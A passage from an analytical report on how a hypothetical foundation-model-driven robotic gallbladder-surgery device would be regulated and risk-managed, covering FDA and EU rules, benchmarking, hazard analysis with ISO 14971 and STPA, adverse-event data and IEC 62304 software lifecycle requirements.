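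The two main associations of device makers objected in 2025 that the FDA's draft guidance took a one-size-fits-all approach, concentrating on complex AI devices and neglecting simpler ones (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*). Even if they are right, the gallbladder device would be one of the complex ones, so its maker can reasonably base its plans on the current draft.

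### The discussion paper on generative AI

Of these documents, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper deals most directly with foundation models but has the least authority. It is not guidance, even in draft, and it sets no requirements for makers. The FDA states that the paper does not propose policy changes or communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do what it describes.

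Formal policy could be years away. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. Guidance may come sooner this time, since Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is one of the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

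There is little precedent so far. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, cites UpDoc, which received a 510(k) clearance in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to handle the conversation, with a deterministic protocol underneath. A surgical equivalent, in which a model talks with the surgeon while conventional software moves the instruments, would be much easier to defend than a device whose model controls the instruments.

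### Two scales of risk

Besides the four steps of activity described earlier, the discussion paper ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In FDA examples given by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both outputs only give information. A device that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection ranks below one that starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke.

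Lenz sees a parallel with ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. In this view, harm becomes more probable as a device gains autonomy, because people check less of what it does. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because the activity scale does not measure how often the model is wrong. An unreliable device that only gives advice could harm more patients than a very reliable one that acts alone.

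The gallbladder device would count as acting under supervision, with severe consequences if it cuts the wrong duct, but its place on the activity scale is open to challenge. The FDA would judge how directive advice is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The same reasoning should apply to a stop control. If the scissors can close before the surgeon can react, the cut is autonomous in practice, even if the device is labeled as supervised.

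*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that a device's risk could also be higher if it is meant for patients, who may be less able to judge an output, or for generalists instead of specialists. By that logic, a gallbladder device for experienced surgeons would need a weaker safety case than one that lets a less experienced surgeon operate where no expert is available. Yet supporters of autonomy hope that it will improve access to surgery in such places, among other benefits.

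Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the two scales relate to classes I to III, or how much evidence it would want at each point. The maker of the gallbladder device therefore cannot use the scales to decide between De Novo and PMA.

### Ten things to test

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a new way to evaluate generative devices before sale, based on how medicine assesses doctors, because the devices' outputs vary and the devices change over time. Examiners do not test a doctor on every case the doctor might meet, and they could not test a device with open-ended inputs that way either. The maker would instead benchmark the device by running a large number of tests without patients, then confirm the results in clinical settings. It would test the finished device, not the foundation model alone.

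The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking, and which ones to use would depend on the device's intended use and risk. The middle column of the table follows Innolitics, and the last column gives a possible counterpart for the gallbladder device.

| Element | What the FDA would examine | Possible test for the gallbladder device |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much | Does it stop and alert the surgeon when bleeding hides the duct? |
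| S.2 Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, drift in long conversations, excessive refusal | Does it refuse to cut any structure other than the cystic duct and artery? |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | When it reports 95% confidence in the anatomy, is it right 95% of the time? |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations | Does it follow accepted criteria for identifying the duct? |
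| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, completeness, settling on an answer too early | Does it ask for a better view before it commits to a clip? |
| E.3 Quantities and measurements | Dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversion, implausible values | Does it measure the distance to the common bile duct correctly? |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | Can the surgeon see from the display that a proposed clip is wrong? |
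| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased inputs, order of inputs, long conversations | Does it choose the same structure with different starting random numbers? |
| R.2 Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Does it do as well with inflamed tissue or unusual anatomy? |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | Does it notice a clip that failed to close, and wait for consent before cutting? |

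Most of the FDA's examples concern conversation or knowledge. They do not include force, speed or tissue movement, so the maker would need to add tests for these. The last element, A.1, is for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It fits the gallbladder device best. With a human checkpoint before each irreversible action, the surgeon would approve the position of the clips and then, after seeing them closed, approve the cut. The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agentic systems, but it has asked whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

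The comparison with doctors is imperfect because learned controllers are less consistent. An exam can sample a doctor's skills because someone who does well on hard questions can usually handle similar, easier ones. GR00T-H, however, tied knots reliably but usually failed to cut the thread. A maker should therefore test clipping and cutting separately and not let a high score in one make up for a low score in the other.

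The FDA's principles for benchmarking would require the maker to set its methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever judges the results, whether experts or another language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Arnold & Porter add that the FDA may let qualified third parties run some of the tests or manage the test data.

The discussion paper also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients. Leakage is also a problem for surgical models. If a developer has trained a model on a public collection of gallbladder operations, a test drawn from that collection would overstate the model's performance.

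### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- Retrospective evaluation: the device processes data from past patients, with synthetic data where real data are scarce.
- Shadow deployment: the device runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden and do not affect the patient.
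- Standardised patient interactions: trained actors play patients.
- Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's outputs in real cases.
- Prospective study: researchers follow patients treated with the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. The gallbladder device almost certainly would. In a recorded or shadowed operation, the surgeon's movements determine what the camera shows next, so the model never encounters the results of its own mistakes. The simulated appendix removals showed how misleading a test under those conditions can be.

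The less demanding methods can still provide part of the evidence. To test whether the model can recognise the duct before any patient is involved, the maker could run it on recordings of past operations, have it mark where it would place each clip, and ask independent surgeons to judge the choices. Clip placement can't be tested on actors, so the maker would have to run trials on tissue and live animals instead.

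The standard a device must meet is less clear. For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. A device could match a typical surgeon but fall short of the panel, because a panel that can replay a recording may spot hazards that the surgeon misses during an operation. Digital Health Insights points out that human clinicians have no strict error limit that could serve as a pass mark for devices. The FDA also asks how large these comparison studies should be.

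### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most disputed idea in the discussion paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

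Innolitics strongly favour relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. They argue that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues after the model or the patients change, and it can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics have a commercial interest, since their clients would save money, but their argument about changing conditions is sound because a study before sale might well miss the effect of changes such as worn instruments or a replaced camera.

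Lenz doubts that the FDA would go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Device makers may resist new duties as well. When the FDA asked about monitoring AI devices in an earlier consultation, industry groups argued that existing controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. If the industry wants lighter evidence before sale and no new duties after it, the FDA would accept more uncertainty and get nothing in return.

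A more basic objection for the gallbladder device is that the main uncertainty is about safety, while the earlier guidance that Lenz cites dealt with remaining questions about effectiveness. Monitoring detects a wrong cut only after a patient has suffered it. If the device cuts the common bile duct in 1 operation in 200, and hospitals use it 1,000 times before anyone reviews the results, it would injure about five patients. If clinicians review a random 5% of operations, the chance that their sample includes none of the five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Hospitals would probably report some of the injuries anyway, but some bile duct injuries come to light only days or weeks later.

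A maker could reduce this danger by releasing the device at a few hospitals and reviewing every recording before expanding. This monitoring would add useful evidence, but it would not justify releasing a device whose rate of wrong cuts is unknown.

Model updates raise a related problem because the supplier of a foundation model may make them without the device maker's involvement. The FDA is considering several ways to handle changes, including a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), under which it approves specified changes in advance.

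### A confidential file on the foundation model

The maker of the gallbladder device may know little about how another company trained the model it builds on. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA's list of contents for the file includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups, guardrails, and commitments to give notice of updates.

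The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. In a safety case, the file could support claims about where the model came from and what its developer knows about its failures. Only tests of the finished device can support the claim that the model recognises a cystic duct.

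The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics suggests that developers could use such files to attract device makers as customers. That might work for a company that specialises in medical models, but the medical device market may be too small to persuade a developer of general-purpose models.

### European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation applies. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The classes, in order of increasing risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. The regulation puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. A notified body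 could well apply this rule to the gallbladder device, because the model's interpretation of the anatomy determines where it cuts. The maker would also need clinical evidence. It could use data from an equivalent device if it showed that the two are technically, biologically and clinically alike, but this would be very difficult for a new foundation model.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act originally applied them to such products from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed that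 most of these requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The gallbladder device still needs animal and human trials and would probably reach the market after 2028, so the delay matters less to its maker than whether the requirements will apply at all.

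## Setting the limits of use and finding the hazards

On any approval route, the maker has to define where the gallbladder device may act and work out how it could hurt a patient there. Both tasks need a more exact description of the device.

### The gallbladder device in numbers

The surgeon uses the console of a remote-controlled robot to free the cystic duct and artery from the surrounding tissue, then gives one of a few fixed commands. The VLA proposes where to clip. After the surgeon approves, the VLA places three clips on the duct and three on the artery, then waits for a second approval before cutting them. The instrument tips move at no more than 5 millimetres a second and must stay at least 2 millimetres from the common bile duct. Both limits are assumptions for this example and don't come from a standard.

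At full speed, a tip crosses the 2-millimetre margin in 0.4 seconds. In the earlier calculation, the model's average action relied on an image half a second old, and the last action in each chunk on an image 0.9 seconds old, so the tip could reach the duct before the model used a newer image. If the device executed 10 steps per chunk instead of 25, no action would rely on an image more than 0.4 seconds old. That would still leave no time for braking, or for a duct that moves towards the tip. Enforcing the margin therefore requires a faster check that doesn't depend on the model.

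The device also needs a reference rate, which is how often surgeons injure the bile duct without it. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies of gallbladder removal and found 18,259 injuries in 6,513,599 operations, a rate of 0.28%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an injury. A British study in the pool counted only injuries that needed reconstruction and found 0.09%, while a Swedish study found 1.46%.

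The pooled data end in 2016 and exclude robotic operations, which may have a different rate. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) found that, among older Americans in hospital, the rate of injuries needing surgical repair was 0.72% with a robot and 0.23% with ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons' inexperience with the robot may explain part of the gap. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that surgeons need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the keyhole rate, and 87% of the surgeons it covers had done fewer than ten. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites series in which experienced operators had rates of 0.0% to 0.1%, and a study of urgent cases in which the rate was about 0.38% for both methods.

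A maker could choose 0.72% as its reference and present a device with an injury rate of 0.6% as an improvement, although the device would injure patients more than twice as often as keyhole surgery did in the same study. Most patients could have keyhole surgery instead, so 0.3% is the fairer reference. That rate covers the whole operation, including the dissection that the surgeon still does, so the clipping and cutting step can account for only part of it if the operation is to be no more dangerous than before.

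### Writing the operating envelope

ISO 14971, the risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019), lists typical elements of a device's intended use, including the medical indication, the patients, the part of the body, the user and the environment. The operating envelope turns such elements into conditions that a person or a system can check.

| Element | Limit for the gallbladder device | Check |
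|---|---|---|
| Reason for surgery | Planned removal, no acute inflammation | The surgeon confirms it from the patient's record and the first view inside |
| Patients | Adults with no earlier bile duct surgery and no known unusual ducts | The surgeon confirms it from the record and scans |
| Anatomy in view | Two tubes, and only two, enter the gallbladder | The surgeon marks both, and a separate image check has to agree |
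| Task | Clip and cut the cystic duct and artery | Software rejects every other command |
| Equipment | One model each of robot, endoscope, clip applier and scissors | The robot reads each part's electronic identity and use count |
| User | A surgeon with training on the device, at the console | Login and a sensor in the console |
| Motion | At most 5 mm/s, at least 2 mm from the common bile duct | Joint sensors give the speed, and image analysis estimates the distance |

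The checks are not equally reliable. Sensors can measure speed and identify equipment directly, but checking the anatomy and the distance to the duct requires software that interprets images, and an image that causes an error in the model may cause one in that software too. Switching to a different endoscope could also cause errors in the software, as happened with the phase-recognition network in the rabbit operations. A separate check is more useful if it uses a different source of information, such as a fluorescent dye that makes bile ducts visible in near-infrared light. Mukadam and colleagues report that the dye improved identification of the ducts in randomised trials, although the trials did not clearly show fewer injuries.

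The surgeon's confirmation can also be unreliable. Before they clip, surgeons use a set of criteria called the critical view of safety, which includes the condition that exactly two tubes enter the gallbladder. Burns and colleagues cite one study in which only 12.4% of operation notes described this view correctly, and a survey in which 21.8% of 446 respondents identified its elements. A tick box labelled "critical view achieved" would therefore be weak evidence. It would be better for the surgeon to mark the two tubes on the image and for the device to save it for later review.

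Narrowing the limits of use can make the safety case easier, but the device helps fewer people. Burns and colleagues found that acute inflammation of the gallbladder raised the odds of bile duct injury by a factor of 1.74, which is a good reason to exclude patients who have it at first. But in the *Learning Curve* data, 77.9% of the older patients who had robotic surgery had acute inflammation. The proportion would be lower among younger patients who go home the same day, but the exclusion would still rule out many of the difficult cases in which surgeons might most want help.

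Not every risk factor should become an exclusion. Men had 1.27 times the odds of injury, but a device for women only would be hard to justify, so the maker should test it on enough men to measure the difference. Unusual bile ducts raised the odds about 16-fold in one study, but only about eight of its 1,289 patients were injured, so the true increase could be anywhere from 3-fold to 84-fold. The maker should exclude patients with known unusual ducts, but surgeons sometimes discover them only during the operation. Agler lists failure to adapt to unusual anatomy among the risks of autonomous devices.

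### Enforcing the envelope

The model can do more than its limits of use allow. A model that can clip a cystic artery can probably attempt to clip any bleeding vessel, and a surgeon might ask it to in an emergency. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider such reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

Instructing the model to clip only the cystic duct and artery does not ensure that it will, because models can misread instructions. Conventional software between the model and the motors must enforce the limits by passing on a movement command only when every condition in the table holds. If a check returns no result, perhaps because smoke obscures the camera's view, the software should treat the condition as unmet.

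The conditions need checking at different times: the patient's record once before the operation, the equipment whenever someone changes an instrument, and the view and the motion throughout. If a condition fails while the clip applier is half closed around a duct, the device needs a safe state to enter, and freezing may not be safe.

The envelope also limits the claims that the test results can support. If the maker tested clips with only one endoscope, the results support a claim only about that endoscope. To add another endoscope, the maker needs new evidence as well as a new entry in the software's list.

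### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

For the gallbladder device, one hazard is the powered scissors, which can close on the wrong tube. If fat hides the point where the ducts join, the model may propose the common bile duct as the cystic duct, and the surgeon may approve. The hazardous situation begins when the common bile duct lies between the blades, and the harm is a cut duct. This harm is severe. Burns and colleagues associate bile duct injury with up to a threefold increase in mortality.

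The maker can estimate the probability of harm by multiplying how often the hazardous situation arises by how often it leads to harm. Suppose the model proposes the wrong duct in 1 operation in 100, and the surgeon misses 1 in 10 of these errors. If every missed error leads to a cut, the injury rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is a third of the reference rate. But the surgeon's miss rate has to be measured on images the model got wrong, because fat that obscures the anatomy for the model also obscures it for the surgeon. If the surgeon misses half of those errors, the injury rate is 0.5%, well above the reference rate.

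The maker then compares each risk with criteria it set in advance. ISO 14971 requires these criteria to be objective but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, so the maker has to justify treating 0.3% as low enough. The maker may also have no credible probability for a new model. iTeh Standards' *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* describes a companion report that covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A cautious maker would judge the risk of a cut bile duct by its severity until trials provided a probability.

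If a risk is too high, the maker has to reduce it, preferably by changing the design, for example by adding a mechanism that keeps the scissors locked until the clips are in place. The next choice is a protective measure such as an alarm or a monitor. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people remembering them under pressure.

The standard also requires the maker to examine new risks that the controls can create. For example, a surgeon who has to approve every small movement may start to approve without looking. The risk that remains after the controls is called the residual risk. The maker evaluates it for each hazard and then for the device as a whole, since many small risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

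### Guidance for machine learning

ISO 14971 applies to every medical device but contains little about how learned software fails. In 2023, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (BS/AAMI 34971), which adds guidance on these failures without changing the ISO 14971 process. The FDA had recognised a 2022 version of the guide, according to AAMI (2023).

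The guide describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow behind the wolves. The gallbladder device could learn a similar shortcut, because in nearly all its training demonstrations the correct tube is the one the surgeon has exposed and is holding taut. It could learn to clip whichever tube the surgeon presents, without learning to recognise a cystic duct. It would then score well on ordinary operations but clip the wrong tube in the rare operation where the surgeon has exposed it, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable. To find this fault, the maker would need test scenes in which someone deliberately presents the wrong tube.

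BSI and AAMI also warn that makers may overlook hazards because they lack experience with similar devices. This warning applies strongly to foundation models, since none appears to have cut tissue in a human patient yet.

In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), its own machine-learning companion to the standard. It explicitly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The gallbladder device builds on a vision-language model and generates its movements from random numbers, so it probably falls under the exclusion. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because generative models also fit the document's own definition of machine learning. NSF expects makers of devices near the boundary to decide for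 themselves whether the document applies and to justify the decision.

The maker can still use parts of the ISO final draft (2026). NSF praises its table of hazards, which covers problems such as poor data and excessive trust in the device. The draft recommends a risk team that includes people who understand the clinical work and people who understand the model. It also advises setting the acceptance criteria before development, so that test results can't influence them. But according to NSF, the draft seldom explains how to measure a risk, and it assumes a model with a limited range of outputs and a definable correct answer. Neither condition is guaranteed for the gallbladder device.

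### Looking for unsafe actions

Many traditional methods of hazard analysis start with a failed part and trace the consequences. This works well for a broken cable, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) can move surgical scissors to the wrong duct even when no part has broken.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) shows why with the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the movement produced false signals from the sensors that detect a landing. The software then shut down the engines, as designed for a landing, while the craft was still 40 metres above the ground. The combination destroyed the spacecraft, although the sensors and the software had each behaved as expected.

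Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. For the gallbladder device, they would go as follows:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a bile duct injury, and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as scissors closing around the wrong tube.
2. Draw the control structure. The surgeon commands the model, the model sends target positions to the low-level controller, and that controller drives the instruments. Camera images and joint positions return as feedback.
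3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and add controls.

*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* breaks an unsafe command into its source, its type, the command itself and the context. In its example, an operator opens a train's doors while the train is moving. The context matters because opening the doors is safe when the train is stopped at a platform. Similarly, closing surgical scissors is safe on a clipped cystic duct but disastrous on the common bile duct.

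| Unsafe action | Possible causes | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model closes the clip applier on the common bile duct | The two ducts look alike; fat hides where they join; the surgeon has exposed the wrong tube | Surgeon marks the anatomy; separate check with fluorescent dye; approval before clipping |
| The model closes the scissors before the clips are secure | A clip failed to close; the applier was empty; blood hides the clip | Lock on the scissors until sensors and images confirm the clips; second approval |
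| The model continues a movement after the duct has shifted | Breathing or a pull from another instrument; an image up to 0.9 seconds old | Shorter chunks; speed limit; separate tracking of the duct |
| The model does not stop when bleeding hides the anatomy | Few examples of bleeding in training; no detector for a poor view | Monitor for image quality; a stop control that bypasses the model |
| The surgeon approves a cut on the wrong tube | The same misleading view; too much trust in the device; a habit of approving | Display that shows the tube's full course; X-ray of the ducts in doubtful cases; tests with surgeons |

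Writing the first column requires only a list of the commands the model can send and the situations in which they would do harm, not an understanding of the network's internals. Each row can also become a requirement, such as "the scissors must not close unless every clip is secure". These requirements give the maker part of the specification that a VLA otherwise lacks, because they define some forbidden movements, though not what a correct movement is.

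The causes are harder to establish. In a later version of the same slides, Thomas (2024) divides a controller into a process model, which represents the state of the controlled system, and an algorithm that chooses the command. Engineers could find the Mars lander's error in its process model, which wrongly indicated that the craft had landed. A VLA has no separate process model to inspect because its representation of the anatomy and its choice of movement are spread through the same network. The causes in the table are therefore hypotheses that the maker has to test, for example by hiding the junction of the ducts in only some scenes.

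Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, as well as others, at lower cost. This is weaker evidence than an independent trial, because Leveson developed the method and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons. STPA can supply the list of hazards for ISO 14971, but it gives no probabilities, so the maker still has to estimate how likely each hazard is.

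### What field reports add

The five rows focus on the model's commands and the surgeon's approval, as a team excited or worried about a new model might do. Much else can go wrong, as reports from hospitals show. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected device problems. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations during that period.

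Many of the problems were mechanical or electrical. In 1,557 reports, burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients. Another 1,111 reports described electrical arcing or damaged instrument covers, with 193 injuries. An STPA of the whole robot could include these failures, but the table above does not. They matter more when a model controls the robot, because a surgeon who sees a broken tip knows to stop, while the surgical model GR00T-H, for example, cannot detect a failed instrument.

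A further 1,078 reports, which included 52 injuries and two deaths, involved instruments that moved without a command, failed to respond or otherwise operated in unintended ways. A surgeon using a remote-controlled robot can recognise an uncommanded movement because their own hands are still. The model moves the gallbladder device, so a surgeon could mistake a motor fault for the model's normal behaviour. The maker should add this hazard and a control for it, such as an independent check that the instrument made the movement the model requested.

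Stopping the robot can also disrupt the operation. Of 536 reports of system errors, in which the robot's own safety mechanisms had detected a fault, 330 ended with the team converting to a non-robotic technique. A monitor that stops the gallbladder device too readily would cause more such conversions, so the hazard list has to include unnecessary stops.

Single causes were often hard to identify. In one case that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an error it could not recover from. The team was not adequately trained for this failure, and the surgeon continued, working the camera by hand, instead of converting. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. A table with one unsafe action per row can miss such combinations, so the maker should also work through what happens when two or three of the actions occur together.

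These figures can't provide a failure rate for a safety case. The reports amount to 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, while individual hospitals published an average of 3 per 100. Manufacturers and distributors submitted 98% of the reports, and changes in their reporting practices can look like changes in safety. The data also describe robots that surgeons controlled by hand more than a decade ago. The maker can best use the data to check whether its hazard list covers each kind of event in the database.

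More recent reports concern AI itself. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation that appeared in Tuoi Tre News in February, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so on the market, without AI, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the company added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

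Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the device or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and the FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, can duplicate one another and cannot establish blame by themselves. There is also no count of the operations that used the device. Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, so greater use alone would explain the increase only if use had grown about ninefold. Sales growth, publicity and lawsuits could each account for some of the increase.

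The case still points to a hazard that the maker of the gallbladder device could easily overlook. TruDi gives information and leaves every movement to the surgeon, but a wrong position on a screen can still lead the surgeon to an artery. Several controls in the STPA table rely on a display to help the surgeon catch the model's mistakes. If the display labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct, a surgeon who would otherwise have hesitated could go ahead. The display therefore needs its own row in the table and its own tests.

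The dispute also shows why the maker should keep detailed records, since an investigator with only a short report cannot tell whether the AI, the surgeon or the anatomy caused an injury. The gallbladder device could save the model version, camera images, joint positions, instruction, surgeon's approvals and random starting numbers. With flow matching, the inputs and those numbers determine the motion, so an investigator could rerun the same model and see whether it had chosen the wrong duct.

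## Applying IEC 62304 and controlling changes to the model

The hazard analysis produced requirements such as "the scissors must not close unless every clip is secure". The maker has to build software that meets these requirements and keep it safe through years of updates. The usual standard for this work is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The FDA recognises the amended edition, according to *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor guide from IntuitionLabs.

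IEC 62304 specifies activities and records, not product performance. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) places validation and final release of the device outside the standard's scope. In a safety case, compliance therefore supports the claim that the maker developed the software carefully, but gives little support to the claim that the model recognises a cystic duct. Careful development still matters. IntuitionLabs cites data in which faults in design or software processes accounted for 50% of recalls of AI devices, compared with 22% across all 510(k) devices.

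### Safety classes

The standard sorts software by the worst harm it could contribute to, after counting any protection outside the software:

- Class A: no hazardous situation, or only an acceptable risk.
- Class B: an unacceptable risk of injury, but not of serious injury.
- Class C: an unacceptable risk of serious injury or death.

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, explains that software is class C by default until it is classified. Manufacturers classify software on the assumption that it will fail, so good test results cannot lower the class. The gallbladder device would be class C even if it had placed all 200 test clips correctly.

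Protection outside the software can lower the software's safety class. The Johner Institute's examples include a motor that physically cannot exceed a certain speed, a second software system on its own hardware, and a user who checks a value before it takes effect. The older *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), from Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies, was stricter. It accepted only hardware and ruled out review by a doctor.

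The surgeon's approval would not easily justify putting the device in class B, because the surgeon approves only the clip's position and relies on the same, possibly misleading, view that the model uses.

### The activities, one by one

All the activities below apply to the gallbladder device because it is in class C. The last column gives a judgement of how well each one fits a learned controller.

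| Activity (clause) | Classes | For the gallbladder device | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5.1) | A, B, C | The plan also has to cover collecting data, labelling and training | Needs reinterpretation |
| Requirements (5.2) | A, B, C | Forbidden movements have exact requirements; recognising a duct needs a permitted error rate | Needs reinterpretation |
| Architecture (5.3) | B, C | The network is one component with defined inputs and outputs | Unchanged |
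| Detailed design (5.4) | C | Nobody designed the individual weights | No clear meaning |
| Writing units (5.5) | A, B, C | Programmers write the code that runs the network; training produces the weights | Needs reinterpretation |
| Verifying units (5.5) | B, C | Works for ordinary code, but the weights have no parts with separate jobs | No clear meaning |
| Integration (5.6) | B, C | Tests show whether camera, network and arm exchange the right data in time | Unchanged |
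| System testing (5.7) | A, B, C | A pass becomes a success rate over many runs | Needs reinterpretation |
| Release (5.8) | A, B, C | The list of known faults includes kinds of scene in which the model fails | Needs reinterpretation |
| Maintenance (6) | A, B, C | New training data or a reworded command counts as a software change | Needs reinterpretation |
| Risk management (7) | Mainly B, C | The causes of a wrong movement are hypotheses to test | Needs reinterpretation |
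| Configuration management (8) | A, B, C | Data, training settings and weights need version numbers, as code does | Needs reinterpretation |
| Problem resolution (9) | A, B, C | Engineers can replay a wrong clip but cannot find the faulty line | Needs reinterpretation |

A unit is a piece of software that the maker chooses not to divide further. IEC's definition of a software item includes control data as well as code, so the weights seem to fall within the standard. But no choice of unit works well. If the whole network is one unit, verifying the unit means testing the whole model. If each layer is a unit, a test can confirm that the layer multiplies its inputs by its weights correctly, but a layer of random weights would also pass.

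The requirement for detailed design fits a trained network even less well. Class B software needs no written detailed design because, according to Team-NB, the design exists in the minds of the developers and testers, but nobody has a trained network's design in mind. The maker can document the layers, the data and the training procedure. This record explains how the weights were produced, but not why the model sends the clip applier to one tube rather than another. An assessor may accept it as the detailed design, but the maker should not use it in a safety case as evidence about the model's judgement.

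Traceability, the linking of each requirement to what fulfils it, is a limited problem for a foundation model. According to Team-NB, the standard requires such links for tests, risk controls and changes. The maker can link "do not clip the common bile duct" to a set of test scenes and an independent check, but not to particular weights, so after a failure it has no specific part of the network to repair. The usual remedy is more training, which can also change the model's behaviour in other scenes.

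The software used for training also needs validation. In *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), this validation includes showing that training found an "optimal" set of parameters for the given data and settings. No manufacturer could show this for a network with billions of weights, and the simulated appendix removals showed that the lowest error doesn't necessarily mean the safest movements. A more realistic goal is to show that the training software works as specified and that a second run on the same data produces a model with nearly the same test results.

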